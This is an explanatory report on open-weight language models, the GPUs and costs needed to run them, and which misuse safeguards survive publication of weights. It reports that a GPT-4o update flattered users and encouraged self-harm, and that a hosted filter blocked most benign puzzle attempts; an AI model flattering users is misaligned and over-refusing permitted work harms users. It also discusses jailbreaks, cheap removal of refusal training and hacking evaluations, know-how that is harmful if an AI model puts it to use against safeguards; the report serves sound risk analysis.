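# Open AI model weights and the chips that run them: what becomes available and whether it is a safety risk

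## What does a developer hand over by publishing a model's weights?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights the developer has posted on a public site for anyone to download. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine what a model does with the text it receives. Meta helped popularise the practice among large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, when it released Llama in 2023, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its servers, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface (API). OpenAI and Google publish some open-weight models but keep their most capable ones closed.

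Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether publishing the weights of capable models is safe. Supporters say it gives people cheap access to the models, protects privacy and allows independent research. Critics say criminals can download the weights too, and nobody can recall them once they are published. Anyone who downloads the weights of a strong model still needs GPUs to run it. These are the specialised chips on which most AI runs, and few firms can make them.

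### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and instructions for multiplying them, called the architecture. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a row of numbers, multiplies those rows by weights in one layer after another, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

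The Beijing startup Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and 2.8 trillion weights. The model uses only about 104 billion of these weights to produce each token. In this "mixture of experts" design, the layers divide most of their weights among 896 blocks, and a small routing component selects 16 of the blocks for each token.

The weights start out as random numbers, and training gives them their values. The model predicts the next token of a passage, and a program measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. This step, repeated over trillions of tokens, is called "pre-training". The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot pre-trained its earlier K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot then post-trained the model, first on synthetic examples of tool use and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model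 attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Developers also use post-training to make a model refuse harmful requests.

Fine-tuning continues training from finished weights, using far fewer examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own records and get a file of the same size with slightly different numbers. Inference means running the model to get outputs, such as a chatbot's replies, while the weights stay fixed.

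Distillation is training one model on another model's outputs. It requires only those outputs, so keeping a model's weights private does not fully prevent it. American developers have accused Chinese developers of doing it on a large scale. It also happens in the other direction. Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that the American chipmaker Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron series.

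Training and running a model both consist almost entirely of multiplying large grids of numbers. A GPU does thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, and inference takes about two. For K2, which has 32 billion active weights, that is roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and 6 × 10¹³ for a thousand-token reply. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids the pre-training computation, which is equivalent to generating about 46 billion such replies.

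### From internal use to full release

A developer can keep a model for its own staff, offer it through an app, sell API access, give the weights to approved users only, publish them to everyone, or publish them along with the training data and code. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, identifies making the weights public as the critical step. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer update its filters, watch for misuse, close an account or switch the model off.

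A developer can release the same model in stages. Moonshot offered K3 through its own services in mid-July and posted the weights on July 27. It did much the same with the successor, K3.1 Pro, which it put on its API on October 23. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights on November 5. In the days before each release of weights, the company could observe how people used the model and still decide not to publish them.

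People often call such models "open source", which promises more than most of them deliver. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI. It calls for four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms real, the developer must supply three things:

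- the parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The definition lets a developer withhold training data that it cannot share, provided that it describes where the data came from and how it selected and processed it. Few firms disclose even that much. Nvidia comes closer than most, since it releases the vast majority of Nemotron's training data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the label "open source" therefore tends to overstate how transparent these systems are. They add that the weights are the part that matters for misuse, because someone needs them to repurpose a model.

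### What the Kimi K3 release contained

The main item was the weights, a 1.56-terabyte download from Hugging Face, the site where most developers post open models. Moonshot also released configuration files and the code that loads the model, which together specify the architecture, and published a technical report. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on the release by Diogenes / Oratis, gives the report's length as 47 pages and lists six engineering repositories released with it, all under standard permissive licences. According to TechInformed, Moonshot recommends running the model with vLLM, SGLang or TokenSpeed, which are inference engines, programs that load weights onto GPUs and serve requests.

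Moonshot did not release the training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the training run. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* found a description of how the company collected the data, but not the datasets. The licence covers "inference and training code", and Moonshot released some useful parts of its training software, including a library for spreading the model's experts across many chips and the sandbox platform used for its reinforcement learning.

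A downloader can do nearly anything with K3 except find out what went into it. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious because "we might not know what's in there". He also worried that such models might send data back to their developers. The weights are only numbers and cannot do this, but the code used to run them could. Moonshot instructs users who load K3 with one popular library to turn on a setting that runs Python files from the repository. A careful user can check those files by reading them, which isn't possible with K3's 2.8 trillion weights.

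Moonshot AI released K3 under a custom licence that lets anyone use, modify, redistribute and sell the model without paying a fee, with two conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. Because some users need permission, the licence doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, whatever else Moonshot publishes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits the company for consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source".

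### Copying, changing and recalling

Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and every copy works as well as the original. K3 fits on a two-terabyte drive and takes about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. On the day of release, Fireworks AI, Together AI, Baseten and other American hosting companies announced that they were offering K3, according to 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch.

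Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune them, which is a large part of their appeal. AI Singapore, for example, adapted Alibaba's Qwen into a model for Southeast Asian languages, and the display maker BOE used Chinese open models to build one for its factories, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and Özcan and colleagues note that this takes minimal cost and effort.

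Nobody can undo a release. If Moonshot deleted K3 from Hugging Face, the hosting companies and everyone else with a copy would still have it. A licence lets the developer sue those who break its terms. This is some use against a cloud company, but very little against an anonymous group or a foreign army. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used the model anyway.

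A developer can therefore build precautions into the model only before publishing its weights. Moonshot seems to have accepted this with K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. Permanence also has a benefit, because a business with its own copy of K3 keeps exactly the model it tested, whereas it can lose a closed model when the developer raises the price, changes the model or retires it.

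GPUs share none of these properties. A thousand people can hold copies of the same weights, but each of them needs a separate GPU to have one of their own. Each chip has to be manufactured and installed in a building with power and cooling. Renting avoids the purchase, but the machine's owner can then cut the customer off, a kind of control the developer gives up by publishing the weights.

Most people who could download K3 in an afternoon don't have the hardware to run it. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends using 64 or more linked accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscriptions three days after K3's debut because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

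### Who publishes strong models, and why

Most of the leading open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese. The scores below come from *开放权重模型比较*, a November comparison by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose index combines nine evaluations. Tencent's figure comes from the Japanese edition, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*.

| Model | Developer | Country | Weights, total (active per token) | Index score |
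|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | China | 774 billion (50 billion) | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 552 billion (16 billion) | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 753 billion (40 billion) | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | US | 594 billion (17 billion) | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 1 trillion (42 billion) | 30 |
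| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 1.1 trillion (52 billion) | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | China | 27 billion (all) | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | US | 501 billion (23 billion) | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | US | 120 billion (12 billion) | 14 |

Alibaba matters more than its row suggests because many people build on its models. By March 2026, Hugging Face hosted more user-made variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

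How much people use open models is harder to say. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in July the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight. But OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around, so its rankings may not reflect overall use. Mozilla figures in Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) give open models 20% of usage by volume and only 4% of revenue. Nobody has a full count, because people can run open models on private servers without reporting it.

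Given that 4%, it is fair to ask why anyone gives away something so expensive to produce. Moonshot's shortage of chips is a large part of its reason. American export controls limit what Chinese laboratories can buy, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that open weights let a developer use computing capacity that other companies have already paid for.

Moonshot also switched to open weights because its first Kimi model, which was closed, attracted so little interest, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. Publishing the weights also attracts customers who refuse to send their data to a Chinese company's servers. Moonshot plans to make money from its own API and subscriptions and, since K3, from the agreements that its licence requires from large hosting companies.

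Other developers have other reasons to publish weights. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so it gains from almost anyone's release. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes researchers who want standing in the global AI community. It also describes competitive pressure strong enough that Baidu released Ernie 4.5 openly in June 2025, even though its chief executive had been a prominent defender of closed models. The Chinese government has also encouraged open releases. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that releasing models openly can support a lasting business, and see no guarantee that Beijing's support will continue. If the business fails or the support ends, new releases could slow down, but the models already published would stay in circulation.

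## What hardware does it take to use a downloaded model?

A GPU runs a model at a useful speed only if the weights fit in the memory mounted beside the chip. Memory therefore determines how many GPUs a user must buy or rent, and that number determines most of the cost.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed to store a model's weights is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used for each one. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up almost 1,500 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory, and its B300, a leading data-centre GPU, has 288 GB.

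Users shrink a model by rounding its weights to a lower precision, which engineers call quantisation. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale factor for each block to keep the errors small. Rounding to 8 bits usually reduces quality only slightly. Rounding to 4 bits can reduce it more, unless the developer trains the model for it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. At half a byte each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights should take up 1.4 terabytes (TB), but the published file is 1.56 TB, according to Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs. The scale factors and the parts of the model kept at a higher precision make up the difference.

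vLLM's *GLM-5.2* (2026), a deployment guide, gives the minimum GPU memory for that model as 1,786 GB at 16 bits, 893 GB at 8 bits and 558 GB for a version that Nvidia rounded mostly to 4 bits. Each figure is about a fifth larger than the weights alone.

Some of the extra memory is for the key-value cache. A model uses every earlier token in the conversation to produce the next one, and the cache stores its intermediate results for those tokens so that the software doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows as the conversation gets longer, and each conversation needs its own. It matters most for agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps by calling tools such as a code editor. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes coding sessions in which the model reads about 27,000 tokens per request on average and up to 131,000.

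K3's design limits this growth. According to Moonshot AI, 69 of its 93 layers keep a fixed-size summary of the conversation instead of the ordinary cache. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) likens the size of one layer's summary to that of the ordinary cache for a few thousand tokens. The design therefore saves no memory in a short chat but a great deal in a session of a million tokens.

A mixture-of-experts model needs all its weights in memory, even though it uses few of them at a time, because the set of experts changes with every token. K3's 104 billion active weights take up about 52 GB at 4 bits. A fast solid-state drive reading 10 GB per second would take about five seconds to supply them for a single token. Ordinary computer memory is faster than a drive, and hobbyists run large models from it, but it is still many times slower than GPU memory.

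Using only some of a model's weights for each token saves time. Intelligibberish (2026), an unsigned blog, compares two Qwen models at 4 bits on an RTX 4090, the gaming card that preceded the 5090. Qwen 3.6 27B, which uses all its weights for every token, produces 30 to 40 tokens per second. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which is larger but uses only 3 billion weights per token, produces 100 to 120.

### Three models on current hardware

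Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B fits on one gaming card, such as an RTX 5090, if its weights are stored at 4 bits each. It then needs about 14 GB, less than half of that card's memory. At 16 bits it would need 54 GB, more than the card has. If it runs as fast as Qwen 3.6 27B, it generates text faster than most people read.

GLM-5.2 fits on one server. Its weights take up 744 GB at 8 bits per weight, and a standard server with eight of Nvidia's older H200 GPUs has 1,128 GB of GPU memory. A server with eight of the newer B200s has 1,440 GB, which is enough for sessions of up to a million tokens.

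K3 barely fits on a server with eight B300s, according to vLLM, and on the B200 generation it needs 16 GPUs across two servers. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that Hopper GPUs (such as the H100 and H200) can barely serve it. On eight of the newest GPUs, a single user gets 111 tokens per second. A small helper model raises this to 331 by drafting several tokens at a time for K3 to check in one pass. The startup Inferact trained the helper and published it on the day of K3's release.

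One user leaves most of such a machine idle. A GPU can read each weight once and apply it to many conversations, so the same machine can serve more agents until its working memory runs out or replies become too slow. Artificial Analysis measures this limit by replaying recorded coding sessions and adding agents until the speed falls below a target. The lowest target in its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) was 20 tokens per second per agent. Wccftech reported that GB300s (B300-class chips linked in racks) ran 57.5 agents per GPU with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, while H200s ran 1.4. Part of that gap comes from software, since Nvidia tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis had to configure the H200s itself.

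If capacity falls in proportion to model size, K3 could serve about 33 agents per GPU in a large installation, or roughly 2,000 on the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends. A single eight-GPU server would serve fewer agents per GPU, perhaps 100 in total, because K3's weights fill about two-thirds of the server's memory and leave each GPU about a third as much working memory as in the larger installation. For GLM-5.2 on eight B200s, vLLM suggests starting with 32 simultaneous sessions if each may become very long. With ordinary coding sessions, the number could reach a few hundred.

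| Model | GPUs | Weights / GPU memory | Purchase price | Rent per hour | Agents at once (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, 4-bit | 1 RTX 5090 | 14 / 32 GB | under $2,500 | from $0.14 | one to a few |
| GLM-5.2, 8-bit | 8 B200 | 744 / 1,440 GB | several hundred thousand dollars | $24–76 | 32 to a few hundred |
| Kimi K3, minimum | 8 B300 | 1,560 / 2,304 GB | several hundred thousand dollars | $28–87 | 100 |
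| Kimi K3, recommended | 64 B300 | 1,560 / 18,432 GB | several million dollars | $225–694 | 2,000 |

The gaming card's price is from August 2025 and comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a price of "tens of thousands of dollars" per chip. The other purchase prices are rough multiples of that figure and exclude the building, power and cooling.

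Rents vary widely. The low figures use the cheapest offers in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which include machines the owner can take back at short notice. The high figures use the November 28 market prices of $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). It is also unclear whether rents are rising or falling. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reported that B200 rents were 28% higher in November than in May, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers in recent weeks.

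### Running, fine-tuning and training a successor

People who download weights differ greatly in how much computing they can afford. Running a model is the least expensive way to use it. GLM-5.2 has about 40 billion active weights and performs two operations per active weight for each token, or 8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. An agent that processes a million tokens in an afternoon therefore uses about 10¹⁷ operations. Individuals can afford to run a small model on a gaming card or to rent a server for tens of dollars an hour.

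Fine-tuning takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model. Fine-tuning GLM-5.2 on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which eight B200s could in principle complete in minutes. Memory is the harder constraint. In ordinary fine-tuning, the GPUs must also hold a proposed correction for every weight and a record of past corrections. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, GLM-5.2 would need about 12 TB of memory, which takes nine servers with eight B200s each. A popular method freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which needs little more memory than running the model. This lets a hobbyist fine-tune a 27-billion-parameter model on one gaming card, and a small company or university group fine-tune GLM-5.2 on one or two rented servers.

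Training a successor is far more expensive. *GLM-5-FP8*, the model card of an earlier model in the same series, gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, which works out at about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. If a B200 sustains around 10¹⁵ operations per second, training would take 900 of them three months and cost about $18 million at late-November rents. That covers one successful run, but not earlier experiments, post-training or staff. Competing with the leading closed models costs much more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, although much of that presumably went on serving customers.

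Perhaps a few dozen organisations could have trained GLM-5.2. Publishing the weights lets a very large number of others use it, and many of them can change its behaviour with less than a millionth of the computation used to train it.

### Lambert's argument that weights are not enough

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, and gave access to only a few partners. Some commentators argued that an open-weight equivalent would arm attackers everywhere before defenders could fix the world's software. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, replied in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the weights alone don't spread a capability, because users also need a harness (software that gives the model tools and manages its work) and enough GPUs to run it all.

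Lambert guessed from Anthropic's prices that Mythos had about 8 trillion parameters, and estimated that serving a model of that size would take on the order of 100 H100 GPUs, at about $10,000 a day, and might still be slow. Lambert warned readers not to treat these estimates as fact. Far fewer people can get that much hardware than can download a file. Lambert concluded that releasing such a model would give the best attackers better tools but would not be "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet", and accepted that hacking might turn out to be a reason not to release models above some level of ability.

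The estimate is reasonable given its assumptions. One hundred H100s have 8 TB of memory, twice what 8 trillion weights need at 4 bits. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported October prices of $2.74 per GPU-hour in transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. At those rates, Lambert's 100 GPUs cost between $6,600 and $8,500 a day. Three servers of B300s would also hold the model, for between $2,000 and $6,300 a day.

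But a daily price overstates the barrier, because an attacker can rent the three B300 servers for just an afternoon, at $260 an hour or less, and run many agents on them at once. A ransomware gang, a mid-sized company or any government could afford even the full $10,000 a day. The cost does exclude the teenager in Lambert's example and most other people acting alone, which is some protection. It does little to stop organised groups, which are also the most likely to know how to use the model.

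Lambert also wrote that people could not run a leading system through "self-service cloud portals". That soon became less true. Vast.ai, a marketplace for rented GPUs, offers ready-made templates for launching K3, and Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises GPUs up to the B300 by the hour, with no contract and a setup time of about 90 seconds. Both companies are advertising their own services, and neither promises that eight B300s will be available when a customer wants them. The software is easy to get too. vLLM is free and starts K3 with a single command, and Artificial Analysis recorded its coding sessions with open models in OpenCode, a harness that anyone can download. Lambert suggested that Mythos may depend on a better harness that Anthropic keeps private, but no one outside the company can say how much difference it makes.

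Most users don't need to rent GPUs, because hosting companies run open models for them and charge by the token. APXML's *GLM-5.2* lists $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, so $100 buys about 23 million tokens of output. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one.

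Hosts can charge low prices because they keep their GPUs busy. Ornn puts the cost of running open models on rented GPUs at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens, but only if the GPUs are fully used. A person who rents eight B300s for $87 an hour and runs a single K3 session at 331 tokens per second gets 1.2 million tokens an hour, at about $73 per million.

A host can see what its customers ask for and can close their accounts, so a careful criminal would run the model privately. This costs several times more for someone with only enough work for one or two agents, but little extra for someone with enough work for a hundred. Hardware costs therefore deter some misuse, mainly by people who want privacy and need only one or two agents.

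The argument's weakest assumption is that an open model would have to be as large as Mythos to match its abilities. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so it fits on one server. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* rated it as good at hacking as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Lambert had estimated that the leading closed models of that spring had 3 to 5 trillion parameters. If that guess is right, Z.ai matched the hacking skill of models several times larger, and an attacker who uses GLM-5.3 needs eight GPUs rather than the dozens that Lambert's reasoning would suggest.

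### How quickly the hardware requirement falls

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $10,000 a day would cost about $770 a day after one year and $59 after two.

The exact rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even a 3-fold fall each year would reduce Lambert's $10,000 to about $1,100 in two years.

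The fall also does not apply to a particular set of weights. K3 will always need about 1.5 TB of memory at 4 bits, and the rent for a B200 rose between May and November. Better serving software makes each GPU more productive, but much of the fall comes from newer, smaller models that reach the same scores. For open models, that part of the fall depends on developers training such models and choosing to publish them, which several have so far done every few months.

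This trend leads to models that run on hardware people already own. In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far the best models that fit on one gaming card lag behind the best models of any kind. It used four measures: two sets of exam-style questions, a combined index, and a ranking based on users' votes. Models on the gaming card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. On the combined index, for example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from July 2025 scored 53, one point more than OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

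Epoch had published no newer measure of the delay by late November 2026, so this one may be out of date. Epoch also warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make the real delay somewhat longer. None of the four measures tests hacking specifically. More recent scores suggest that small models remain well behind. In Artificial Analysis's November comparison, Qwen3.8 27B scored less than half as high as the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis has rescaled its index since 2025, so these scores can't be converted into a delay in months.

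In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk in favour of running models at home, Osman (2026) forecast that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. This is slower than Epoch's figure of 6 to 12 months, even though GLM-5.2 was already behind the best closed models when Z.ai released it. If Osman is right, someone who can't afford a server will be able to run a model with GLM-5.2's abilities on a gaming card by around the end of 2027, and rental companies and hosts will have no control over how that person uses it.

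## Which safeguards survive publication?

When a developer hosts a model, most of the protections against misuse are system-level safeguards, which run on the developer's servers alongside the model. Model-level safeguards, such as a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, are part of the weights. Someone who downloads the weights therefore receives only the model-level safeguards.

### The protections around a hosted model

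| Protection | While the developer hosts the model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Access checks | The developer verifies customers before allowing sensitive uses | Anyone can download the model |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs read requests and replies and block harmful ones | Users can leave the filters out |
| Monitoring | Staff and software look for misuse across many conversations | The developer can't see what happens on other people's machines |
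| Bans | The developer closes an abuser's account | There is no account to close |
| Patches | The developer replaces a faulty version for everyone | Users can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Existing copies keep working |
| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests | It comes with the weights, but users can undo it |
| Missing knowledge | The model never learned the dangerous material | It stays missing unless someone supplies it |

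Safeguards on hosted models can be very strict. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested models on hacking challenges that involve breaking into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before taking any action, which the researchers attribute to a filter rather than a lack of skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of attempts and apparently solved all the rest. OpenAI also checks who its customers are. The researchers' account passed the first tier of verification partway through the tests, and a specialised model, gpt-5.5-cyber, requires a higher tier.

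Filters this strict also interfere with other work. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a test built from puzzles hidden in stories, the provider's filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles it answered. No filter blocked any attempt with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

Safeguards on hosted models can fail too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals on many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But a company that hosts its model can fix a flaw for every user at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from April 2025, when outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's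 GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Companies that host an open model can still add protections, and developers can publish filters for them to use. The French company Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Such a filter helps a business that wants a well-behaved chatbot, but a user who runs the weights privately can leave it out. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, writes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that such measures "cannot be universally applied once weights are made public".

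The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which anyone with the weights can reverse cheaply. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models whose makers have already reversed it.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses as shipped

Many users never modify a model, so its default behaviour still matters. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without adding filters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. The model still refused most of them when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

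GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when the request didn't sound malicious. CAISI gave it ten tasks from the ExploitBench benchmark. In each task, an agent gets a vulnerable version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, with the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build a working attack. GLM-5.2 never refused, even though each task could run to 300 turns. On sensitive biology questions, it complied less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones.

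The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications) set by SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The SaferAI and CAISI evaluations agree about hacking tasks, as long as nobody states a bad purpose. They differ somewhat on biology, where CAISI recorded some refusals, probably because the questions were different.

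Neither evaluation shows how GLM-5.2's refusal training compares with that of American models. A refusal can come from the model or from a filter in front of it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, treats the two separately. CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with their filters switched on, as the public gets them. This compares the products fairly, but it doesn't show how safe the American models would be if their developers published the weights.

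In its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards off and the refusal training still in place. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 reached 38% of the available goals and GPT-5.5 reached 41%, against 21% for GLM-5.2. Refusal training alone did not stop either American model from building attacks. Much of the hosted versions' protection against this kind of misuse therefore probably comes from the system-level filters, which anyone who downloaded the weights would not have to use.

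Safeguards on other recent open models have been little more effective. UK AISI found that they barely hindered its own evaluations of those models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, still got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. All these tests used models as their developers released them, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

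### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data is a more durable protection. Models acquire most of their knowledge during pre-training, and developers have found it hard to remove that knowledge afterwards.

The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. A quick search for suspicious terms picked out documents, which a small language model could then examine more closely without having to process the whole dataset. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. The researchers then tested the models on specialised biology that serves as a proxy for weapons knowledge, and the models trained on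 filtered data did much worse.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). The models still showed substantial resistance. The researchers report that earlier methods, which try to protect a finished model, could withstand less than a tenth as much further training.

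Ten thousand steps cost little to run. At six operations per weight per token, 300 million tokens take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations for a model of this size. One B200 could in principle do that in three and a half hours, for about $33 at late-November rents. Casper and colleagues also note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If filtering is a real barrier, it is more likely because an attacker must first find and assemble the right text. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

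An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a document containing the answer. Filtering removes facts but leaves the model's general ability to read, summarise and reason. Many people now run models as agents that search the web, so a model can find such a document without the user supplying it.

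A model trained on data filtered to exclude a subject might still be worse at searching for technical answers about it than a model that knows the subject. Human experts search for technical answers more effectively than novices because they know what to look for and can recognise a bad source. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether the same holds for large models. If it does, filtering would still help against users who lack expertise, since neither the user nor the model would know which documents matter.

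Filtering the training data seems to remove little useful ability, at least for most users. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But their filter also discarded many harmless documents, and a model trained this way is presumably less useful to a virologist or vaccine developer.

It is less certain that the method works on the models people worry about. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they might learn more from a few documents that slip through. Nobody knows how much stricter the filter would have to be. It would also have to work in every language in the training data, and on images as well as text. Casper and colleagues cite work that found a filter ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss, which is larger than the models in the experiment. They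 can't say exactly why the results differ, partly because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed.

A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter failed, and fixing it means training the model again. For a model like GLM-5.2, that would cost roughly another $18 million.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering training data seems to have a lasting effect when developers remove a whole field of knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that it works less well on narrow scientific topics and on general tendencies such as rudeness or agreeing to harmful requests. One likely reason is that a model can fill a narrow gap from what it knows about neighbouring subjects.

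A developer can remove a lot of biology from a model's training data without making the model much less useful. The most worrying knowledge is concentrated in specialist literature with a distinctive vocabulary, so a filter can find it. Few customers need that knowledge, and a model trained without texts about dangerous viruses can still write software, draft contracts and answer most medical questions.

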